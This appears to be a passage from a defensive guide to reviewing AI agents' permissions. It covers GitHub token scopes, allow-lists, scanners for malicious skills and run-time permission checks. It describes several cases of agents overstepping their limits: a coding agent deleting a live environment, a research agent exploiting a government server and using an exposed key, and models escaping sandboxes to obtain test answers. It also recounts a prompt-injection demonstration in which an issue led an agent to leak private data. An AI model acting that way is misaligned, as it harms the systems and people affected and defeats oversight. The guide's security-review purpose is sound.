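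The developer wasn't necessarily careless, because the server's documentation gives "repo" as the required scope for all four triage tools. It also lists "repo" first among the minimum scopes it advises people to grant. GitHub has a narrower classic scope, "public_repo", which excludes private repositories, but the documentation doesn't list it for these tools. Even "public_repo" would let the agent change code in every public repository the developer can write to.

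### Counting the surplus

The task needs four tools, two of them able to write, in one repository. The team can put the twelve label names in the agent's instructions, so the agent doesn't need a fifth tool to look them up. Using the paper's round figure of 40 tools:

| | Held | Needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Tools that can write | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Repositories | 60 | 1 | 59 |
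| Tool-repository pairs | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2,396 |

The surplus is 99.8% of the pairs. The 2,400 figure is a little too high, because the exact tool count is 39 and a few tools, such as user search, don't act on a particular repository. The figure also gives the same weight to reading a version tag and merging code, so it measures how much access the agent has rather than how dangerous that access is.

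One of the four necessary tools also does more than the task requires. In October 2025, GitHub merged its tools for creating and updating issues into a single tool, issue_write (GitHub, 2025). An agent that can use issue_write to add a label can also rewrite, close or assign a stranger's bug report. In *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets* (2026), the contributor mattdholloway points out that users have to enable all of issue_write or none of it, and proposes optional single-purpose tools, including one that changes only labels.

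### The combination check

The reviewer then runs the subset check for the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way out. The agent has all three:

- Strangers write the issues.
- The token can read 45 private repositories.
- Anyone can read the agent's comments.

The check also shows that the agent should lose its access to private repositories, which it doesn't need. To do its job, it has to read strangers' issues and post public comments.

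*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) shows that this route works. Two researchers at the security company set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. They posted an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for an agent. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that included the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to another continent and the user's salary.

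The demonstration used a test account and a model that is now old, and a newer model might well refuse. But the server did not malfunction, and a triage agent would carry out requests like the user's many times a day. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant Labs says many users turn this off. The triage agent runs unattended, so nobody would be there to reject a tool call.

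### Why GitHub's protections don't settle it

Invariant Labs said that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing only its server, because the weakness lies in how the parts of the agent system work together. GitHub has since added several protections, but most help this agent only a little.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys. This check could stop the agent from posting a password, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, since a salary doesn't look like a password.

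In December 2025, GitHub began removing hidden text from issues before passing them to the model (GitHub, 2025). An attacker can still write instructions in visible text. People can notice those more easily, but nobody reads the issues before the triage agent processes them.

The same release added a lockdown mode, which withholds text by people who don't have permission to change the repository's code. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had described an early proposal for such a filter as "interesting but crude", because it would also hide many useful contributions. Lockdown mode would hide nearly everything from the triage agent, because the tool for reading an issue returns an error when the issue's author lacks that permission. The server's read-only mode doesn't suit this agent either, because it would remove the tools for labelling and commenting.

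Limiting the token's access works better. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* concludes that a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the demonstrated attack. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need. It warns that fixed token permissions can be too rigid, and it sells software that applies more flexible rules.

This objection has some merit, because a coding assistant might summarise issues in the morning, fix a failing build at noon and work on another repository later. A token narrow enough for one task would block the next. The paper proposes giving such an agent extra permissions for short periods and refusing forbidden combinations of them. In its simulation, an agent under attack obtained temporary access to eight private repositories, but the software refused to let it open a public pull request. The simulation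 only illustrates the idea, using settings the researchers chose for that purpose. The triage agent does one job in one repository, so a fixed token suits it.

### Deciding each entry

The reviewer meets the team and asks which step of the task needs each group of tools. Nobody can name a step that needs pull requests, user search or the other issue tools, so the reviewer refuses them. One developer says the agent might give better answers if it could read the code. The written task doesn't include answering questions, so the reviewer refuses access to the code too. If the team later adds question answering to the task, it can ask for permission to read files in this one repository, which is already public.

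Comments take longer to settle. The reviewer wants the agent to choose from a dozen prewritten replies, so that a stranger can't make it publish arbitrary text under the company's name. The team objects that the comments are useful because they ask each person for specific details, such as which version crashed.

Having a maintainer approve every comment would be slow and might add little protection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though that figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

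They agree to let the agent write comments in free text, but the harness rejects any comment that contains a link and allows only one comment per issue. If the company counts its public repository as a sensitive system, this is an exception to Meta's Rule of Two, because the agent still reads strangers' text and publishes without a person's approval. The head of engineering, who hasn't promised anyone a launch date, accepts the exception for three months and writes down the reason.

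| Entry | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| List issues and read an issue | Narrow | The public repository only |
| Write an issue | Narrow | Labels only, from the list of twelve |
| Add a comment | Narrow and time-limit | One per issue, no links; exception ends after three months |
| Other issue tools | Refuse | No step needs them |
| Pull request tools | Refuse | No step needs them |
| Repository tools | Refuse | The team can ask again if the task changes |
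| Account and user lookup | Refuse | No step needs them |
| Classic token | Refuse | Replace it, then revoke it |

If the team's release of the server includes the tool that changes only labels, the team should use it instead of issue_write. Otherwise, the harness has to reject any issue_write call that changes anything besides labels.

### Rewriting the grant

GitHub's newer type of token, called fine-grained, makes most of this possible. When it introduced them, GitHub (2022) described more than 50 separate permissions, each of which the user can set to no access, read, or read and write. The company can also restrict a token to named repositories. The new grant looks like this:

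- a fine-grained token for the public repository only
- one permission chosen by the team, to read and write issues
- an expiry date 90 days away
- an allow-list of four tools on the server
- harness rules that check the repository name, the labels and the comment

According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, an organisation can require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token, and the person requesting it can enter a justification. Until it is approved, the token can read only public material. A reviewer who is an administrator, or works with one, can therefore stop a launch by withholding approval. However, GitHub automatically approves requests from the organisation's owners, so a developer who is an owner could skip the review. The company can also block classic tokens from its repositories, which would stop the team from going back to its old token when something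 breaks.

The allow-list is necessary because the server handles the two types of token differently. According to GitHub (2026), the server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, but with a fine-grained token it shows all tools and relies on GitHub to refuse forbidden calls. Switching to a fine-grained token would therefore lengthen the agent's default tool list from 39 to 41, even though its permissions had shrunk. A reviewer who looked only at the tool list might think the agent had gained access.

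Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend being selective about tools as one way to make the lethal trifecta less likely. For this agent, an allow-list isn't enough by itself:

| Grant | Tools | Able to write | Repositories | Tool-repository pairs | Private repositories it can read from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token, default tools | 40 | 16 | 60 | 2,400 | 45 |
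| Classic token, allow-list | 4 | 2 | 60 | 240 | 45 |
| Fine-grained token, allow-list, harness rules | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The allow-list on the classic token removes 90% of the pairs but does not prevent the leak. The agent could still read issues in the 45 private repositories, which may describe unreleased products or unfixed security holes, and repeat them in a public comment. The new token prevents this because the agent can no longer read anything private on GitHub.

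The last row depends on the harness rule about repository names. Every fine-grained token can read all public repositories on GitHub, so without the rule the agent could follow a stranger's suggestion to read issues in any of them. That wouldn't expose private data, but it would give the attacker more places to put instructions.

The new token still belongs to one developer, and it will stop working if that person loses access to the repository. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which has its own identity. An app can also issue tokens that expire after an hour. The reviewer asks the team to switch to a GitHub App before the 90 days are up.

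### What the tests could show

Suppose the team tests whether the agent labels 20 sample issues correctly and asks for the right details on each. The agent passed these tests with the classic token and should also pass with the new grant, because the tests use only the four tools in the one repository. The team therefore couldn't have learned from them that the agent had access to 2,400 tool-repository pairs instead of four.

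The reviewer adds three tests that should fail to get through:

- Use the new token, with the allow-list switched off, to read a harmless file in a private repository.
- Ask the harness to close an issue.
- Ask the harness to post a comment containing a link.

The classic token would have allowed the first of these actions, and the original harness would have allowed the other two. The allow-list has to be off for the file test because it would otherwise hide the file-reading tool, leaving the token untested. The reviewer also turns the allow-list back on, requests the tool list, and checks that it contains four tools.

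After these checks, the team revokes the classic token and confirms that GitHub rejects it.

### Risks that remain

The agent can still make mistakes, and strangers can still influence it. Before launch, the reviewer writes down who accepts each remaining risk:

| Remaining risk | What limits it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives an issue the wrong label, and a serious bug waits | A maintainer checks a sample each week | Lead maintainer |
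| A comment misleads or insults someone | One comment per issue, no links; staff can delete it | Head of engineering |
| A label starts another automated process | The twelve labels exclude any that trigger one | Lead maintainer |
| A thief uses the new token to edit or close issues | One repository, 90-day expiry | Head of security |
| Someone later widens the token or the allow-list | An alert and another review | Head of security |

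Wrong labels are probably the most common problem. Each is easy to fix, but a report of a security hole that the agent labels "question" might sit unread for weeks. The company should give people a separate, private way to report security problems, which would also keep the details off a public page.

In some projects, adding a particular label runs a program or hands the issue to a coding agent. A stranger who persuades the triage agent to add that label can start the other process, which may have much broader permissions. This risk is easy to miss, so the reviewer searches the repository's automation settings for labels before agreeing to the list of twelve.

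The agent's own instructions could also leak, because a stranger might persuade it to quote them in a comment. The team removes the name of an unreleased product from the instructions and treats the rest as public.

### How long it takes

A reviewer who already knows GitHub's access settings might spend about two and a half hours on this:

| Step | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the task and request the tool list | 30 |
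| Check what the token allows | 20 |
| Check combinations and automation settings | 20 |
| Meet the team and decide each entry | 40 |
| Test the new grant | 25 |
| Write up the decisions and remaining risks | 15 |
| **Total** | **150** |

These are estimates. Somebody new to GitHub's tokens could easily need a full day, and the team might need half a day to write and test the harness rules. Replacing the token and adding the allow-list would probably take less than an hour, so a team in a hurry should do those first.

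## What the review misses, and what it would have changed in known incidents

Real incidents are a harder test of the review than invented examples, which can be written so that the reviewer finds the problem. Four incidents from December 2025 to August 2026 have a statement from the company involved or fairly solid press coverage. The public accounts don't include permission manifests, so their entries have to be pieced together from company statements and press reports.

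In three of the four incidents, the agent was still in training or testing. A review just before launch would have come too late for these, so a company also needs to review the permissions it gives an agent while testing it.

### A coding agent with an engineer's access

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the Financial Times' account, in which AWS engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to delete and re-create the environment.

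Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's text, also reports Amazon's statements that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

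The credential was therefore probably the entry that mattered. It would have listed the engineer's role, the live environment and the ability to delete that environment. A reviewer could have found this in advance by looking up what the role allowed, without knowing how Kiro behaves.

In this incident, Kiro used the role of the engineer running it. A reviewer who checked Kiro once, using the role engineers were supposed to have, would have seen narrower access than this engineer had. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have needed to check the role of everyone who could run Kiro on live systems, or insist that the agent have its own identity.

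Amazon was defending its AI, but its reply also supports reviewing permissions. If the access settings were at fault, a reviewer who read them might have prevented the disruption. Amazon also said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that in this case an agent did. These positions are compatible, since the agent chose a deletion that the role allowed.

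Amazon gave a similar explanation for a separate incident on its shopping site that involved AI tools. It said the cause had nothing to do with AI, but that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake affect more than it should have. A permission review is largely meant to limit how far such mistakes can spread.

### A research agent on the live internet

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The company has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes at length. One of the model's tasks was to find out what the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

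The agent had trouble finding the figure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, on 19 June the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server through its public page without an account or password.

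The agent read parts of the service's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In its first email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement, as Gibson reports it, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

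OpenAI had given the agent access to the live internet, so the manifest entry might have read "search public websites", with any address allowed. A reviewer could have asked what would stop the agent from doing more than reading published pages, and whether the training needed live websites at all. OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training instead of live websites, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the change to a series of incidents.

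A stored copy would have prevented the breach, because a model can't use it to send commands to someone else's server. But a reviewer who proposed one in May might well have lost the argument, because building the copy takes work, its pages go out of date, and nobody could yet describe the harm it would prevent.

The reviewer couldn't have known that the Medicare service had a flaw. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability only on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. A rule limiting the agent to government statistics sites would still have let it reach the service.

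A reviewer could also have asked who reads the logs listed in the manifest, and how soon. OpenAI had records of the incident, but Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team first documented it about eight weeks later, after a review of billions of past runs. Asking might have shortened that delay without preventing the breach.

### Two agents that got out of their sandboxes

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to an internal test. The models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability. In August, it emerged that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had also escaped its sandbox. It used an unintended internet connection to look for answers on GitHub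 instead of solving the problem in its test.

The manifests for these two tests might both have declared something like "no internet access", but the effective permissions were different. Kimi K3's sandbox already had a connection that it wasn't supposed to have. A reviewer who logged in to the sandbox and tried to open an outside page would probably have found the connection within minutes.

A reviewer who ran the same check on OpenAI's sandbox would probably have failed to open the page and recorded that the limit worked. Finding an unknown vulnerability takes a different kind of investigation, in which specialists may work for weeks and still find nothing.

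For OpenAI's sandbox, the reviewer could have asked what would happen if it failed, including whether a second barrier would stop the agent and whether anyone would get an alert when the agent contacted an outside address. These are reasonable questions about any agent with strong hacking skills, but the reviewer needs to know about those skills to see why the questions matter, and that information has to come from tests of the model.

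### The danger of hindsight

A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that outages involving the company's AI agents were "entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack. That may be right, but the employee said it after the outages. In an experiment by Camerer and colleagues, students who had seen a company's real earnings couldn't ignore them. People who have read about an incident face a similar problem when they judge what a reviewer should have noticed.

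Suppose a company has 200 agents, and 60 of them have permission to open any web address. If one of the 60 causes a serious leak, that permission will look damning in the incident report, even though the other 59 agents had it without incident. A reviewer who had warned about all 60 would have been right about the danger but unable to say which agent would cause trouble.

Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 skill listings and rated 1,621 as having high or critical exposure, meaning that the skill could reach a lot if something went wrong. They judged only 315 of these to be malicious or suspicious. The other 1,306, about four in five, had broad access without any sign of bad intent. This suggests that broad access alone does little to identify the next incident. The four-in-five figure isn't an estimate of how often a warning would be wrong, because skills built without bad intent can still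 cause incidents.

Someone who reconstructs a manifest after an incident will also write a clearer entry than the team would have written beforehand. A reviewer could easily question "Engineer's role, can delete the live environment", but the original entry might have been just a role name in a list of forty. All four reconstructions have this weakness, which probably makes the reviewer look more useful than they would have been.

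A fairer test would use reviewers who don't know the agents' histories. An organisation could give them the original manifest of an agent that caused an incident, mixed with nine from agents that didn't. It would then count how often they questioned the entry involved in the incident, and how many similar entries they questioned in the other nine manifests. The second count is needed because reviewers who object to almost everything would probably question the right entry anyway.

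### Problems that aren't in the list

The support-desk agent's manifest lists a tool for looking up orders, but reviewers can't tell from the manifest that a bug in the tool lets a strangely written order number open other customers' records. To find the bug, they would have to read the tool's code or attack the tool. The review can still limit the damage by restricting what the tool's login can read. If the login can read only dates and amounts, the bug won't expose home addresses.

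An agent can also do harm with a permission it needs. The support-desk agent would be useless if it couldn't write drafts, but a draft can promise a refund the company doesn't owe. The reviewer can make mistakes smaller or easier to undo, for instance by capping drafts per hour, though testing how well the agent writes is a separate job.

Agents sometimes use access that nobody granted them. In another of the Australian incidents, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. Gibson reports that they retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics, and that it is unclear how much of this the agency meant to make available. OpenAI didn't issue the key, so the agent's manifest wouldn't have listed it.

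The effective permissions of an agent on the open internet therefore include whatever other people have left unsecured, so they have no clear boundary. A reviewer can search the agent's own files and settings for stray keys, but can't search every website it might visit. Restricting the addresses it can reach is usually the only practical way to limit what it might find.

The list also goes out of date. Of the skills that Pandey and colleagues studied, 2,871 relied on other software, and 2,830 of these (99%) had at least one dependency without a fixed version. For 75 skills, a dependency came from an address that a stranger might be able to take over. A team that records a digital fingerprint of such a skill can still miss a change, because the software it downloads can change while the skill's own files stay the same. The team should also fix the versions of the skill's dependencies and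 check what those depend on.

### Reading the files and running them

Besides having a language model read each skill's files, Pandey and colleagues had an agent use all but three of the skills in a sandbox while software recorded what happened. A different model usually judged the recording. These are the listings in which at least one of the methods found a risk:

| Method that found a risk | Listings | Share of the total |
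|---|---|---|
| Both | 978 | 29% |
| Reading only | 1,653 | 50% |
| Sandbox only | 708 | 21% |
| **Total** | **3,339** | **100%** |

A reviewer who only read the files would have missed 708 listings, about a fifth of the total, and one who only ran the skills would have missed half. The methods agreed even less often about malicious intent. Of the 336 listings that at least one method flagged as a likely threat, both flagged only 11.

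It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many risks both methods missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

estimated total = (found by reading × found in the sandbox) ÷ found by both

Here that gives 2,631 × 1,686 ÷ 978, or about 4,536 risky listings, of which both methods would have missed about 1,200. But the formula assumes that the two methods look for the same thing and that their misses are unrelated. The results for particular kinds of risk suggest otherwise:

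| Kind of risk | Listings found by reading | Listings found in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority extends beyond the task | 776 | 182 |
| Unvetted outside components | 703 | 1 |
| A compromise could spread beyond one component | 526 | 730 |

Reading was much better at finding authority beyond the task, which is close to what a permission reviewer looks for. The sandbox was better at showing how one component affected others. A reviewer short of time should therefore probably start by reading, then run the agent if it has access to anything important.

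The sandbox missed a lot because each skill usually ran only once. Half of the listings appeared able to run commands on the computer, but only about one in twelve was seen using a command line. Some bundled scripts never ran because nothing in the skill's instructions mentioned them.

Some of the findings are also wrong or hard to interpret. For most skills, the researchers had no comparison run without the skill, so they often couldn't tell whether the skill or the agent had caused an action. When they rescanned 89 listings, 84% of the verdicts on malicious intent stayed the same. The 3,339 are best treated as listings that needed a closer look.

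### How many malicious skills scanners catch

Many organisations will want to scan skills automatically before a person looks at them. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with harmless ones. Each scanner received the skill's files but didn't see an agent use the skill.

| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
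|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a general malware service | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |
| Cisco's static scanner | 26 of 91 (29%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| MalBench, rules only | 31 of 91 (34%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 of 91 (48%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 of 91 (55%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| AgentTrap's own language model judge | 80 of 91 (88%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

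Scanners that used a language model did better than the others, and the best one caught nearly nine in ten malicious tasks. But the researchers who built that scanner also built most of those tasks, which may have given it an advantage. They spread the tasks across many kinds of attack instead of matching how common each kind is, so detection rates on a real marketplace could be higher or lower.

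Even a good scanner raises many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 5% of skills are malicious, which is close to the 5.4% of listings that Pandey and colleagues judged malicious or suspicious. A company that scans 1,000 skills would have 50 malicious ones and 950 harmless ones. At the rates in the table, the results would be roughly these:

| | SkillScan | AgentTrap's judge |
|---|---|---|
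| Malicious skills caught | 27 | 44 |
| Malicious skills missed | 23 | 6 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 76 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 26% | 54% |

A reviewer using SkillScan would have to check about four flagged skills to find each malicious one, and 23 malicious skills would still get through. These figures are rough because the false alarm rates come from only 50 harmless tasks.

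Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tested a scanner that combines five kinds of check, none of which uses a language model. They ran it on 266 malicious skills that they had made themselves and 2,000 harmless ones. It caught about 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate depended heavily on the type of attack:

| Type of attack | Skills tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 93% |
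| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Destroying files on the computer | 11 | 0% |

The last two groups are small. A scanner that catches a quarter of destructive skills would still miss all 11 about 4% of the time. But the zero has a good explanation. A skill that deletes a user's work can look almost the same as one that cleans up temporary files, because the difference is in which files the user wanted to keep.

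A permission reviewer can limit the damage a skill does without deciding whether its author is malicious. They can ask which step of the task requires deleting files, then restrict deletion to one temporary folder. If the skill turns out to be destructive, it can delete only what is in that folder.

These scanners' detection rates show that a clean scan is a poor reason to skip the review, especially when the agent can delete or change something valuable. The rates don't estimate how much a reviewer would miss, because the scanners look for malicious skills, while a permission reviewer mostly looks for unneeded access.

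### Does review cost too much?

A useful agent does no good while it waits for review. If the support-desk agent would save staff 20 hours a week, a two-week wait for a reviewer means losing 40 hours of staff time, even though the review itself might take three hours. Companies that push their staff to use AI may find the wait especially frustrating. Amazon's leadership, for example, had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget.

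Most of the delay in this example comes from the queue, which a company can shorten. The reviewer can work while the developers are still writing the agent's instructions. The team can also launch with the undisputed permissions and add the others later. For instance, the support-desk agent could start by summarising cases while the reviewer and the team discuss whether it should send email.

Whether the remaining cost is worthwhile depends on what the agent could do. A review pays for itself on average if

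*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a serious incident without a review, *s* is the share of such incidents that the review would prevent, *L* is the loss from an incident and *C* is the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose the review and delay cost $4,000, an incident would cost $200,000 and the review would prevent half of such incidents. It then pays if the chance of an incident is above 4%. If the worst incident would cost only $5,000, the review wouldn't pay even if an incident were certain.

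Nobody has measured *p* or *s* for agents, and they can't be estimated from the four incidents, because those were newsworthy failures and there is no count of the agents with similar permissions that worked without trouble. The formula still shows that the objection is right about low-risk agents, which probably need only a five-minute check.

The other part of the objection is that reviewers break things. When Wu and colleagues deleted surplus actions from skills, many legitimate tasks broke. Automatic blocking could also disrupt legitimate work, since the scanners Zhuang and colleagues tested flagged up to 14% of the harmless tasks. When Chen and colleagues ran their scanner on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

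A reviewer can avoid much of this by asking the builders before removing anything and by checking whether a scanner's flag points to a real problem. The team should also test the agent's rare jobs with the reduced permissions before launch. Reviewers will still refuse some useful permissions by mistake, and a company that often reverses refusals should check whether its reviewers understand the agents' work.

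### Do run-time permissions make review unnecessary?

Software can give an agent permissions for one task and remove them afterwards, or check each action as the agent attempts it. If it does this well, reviewing a fixed list of permissions beforehand may seem pointless.

The objection has some force. When a staff member opens a case, a run-time system can let the support-desk agent read only that case. A reviewer can't put the case number in a manifest months earlier. Run-time checks also suit coding assistants and other general-purpose agents.

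But somebody still has to decide what the software may grant. Call this outer limit *O*, and call the permissions for each task *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. Each task's permissions must stay within the limit:

*T*ᵢ ⊆ *O*

Suppose *O* includes permission to read every case and change every order. The agent may hold only a small part of *O* at any moment, but an attacker who can influence its requests may be able to obtain other parts, one task at a time. Over a year, the agent could use all of *O*. The reviewer should therefore examine *O* much as they would an ordinary manifest, and remove the permission to change orders if no task will ever need it.

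Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding each action separately, but their design still requires decisions before deployment, and they include a checklist for that stage. The deploying organisation chooses the agent's tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. The run-time check can then enforce those decisions, but it will let the agent delete the live environment if the policy allows it.

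They also point out that current systems can miss actions that are acceptable one at a time but harmful in total. It's normal for an agent to read one customer's case to write a summary, but probably not to read 10,000 cases in a night, even though each request might pass the same check. A reviewer can ask whether the system counts requests and what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

The software that grants permissions needs a review too. To give the support-desk agent access to any case on request, it must have access to all cases or be able to issue credentials for them. The reviewer should find out who can change its rules and whether the agent can send it requests directly. If the software relies on the agent's explanation of why it needs access, a stranger could write a convincing explanation in a support case for the agent to repeat. Basing the decision on the case number the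 staff member has open, taken from the case system, would be safer.

The reviewer can test this with two harmless dummy cases. They open the first, then have the agent ask for the second and give a plausible reason. If the software grants the request, the agent's access depends on how persuasive it is, and the reviewer should assume the agent can read every case.
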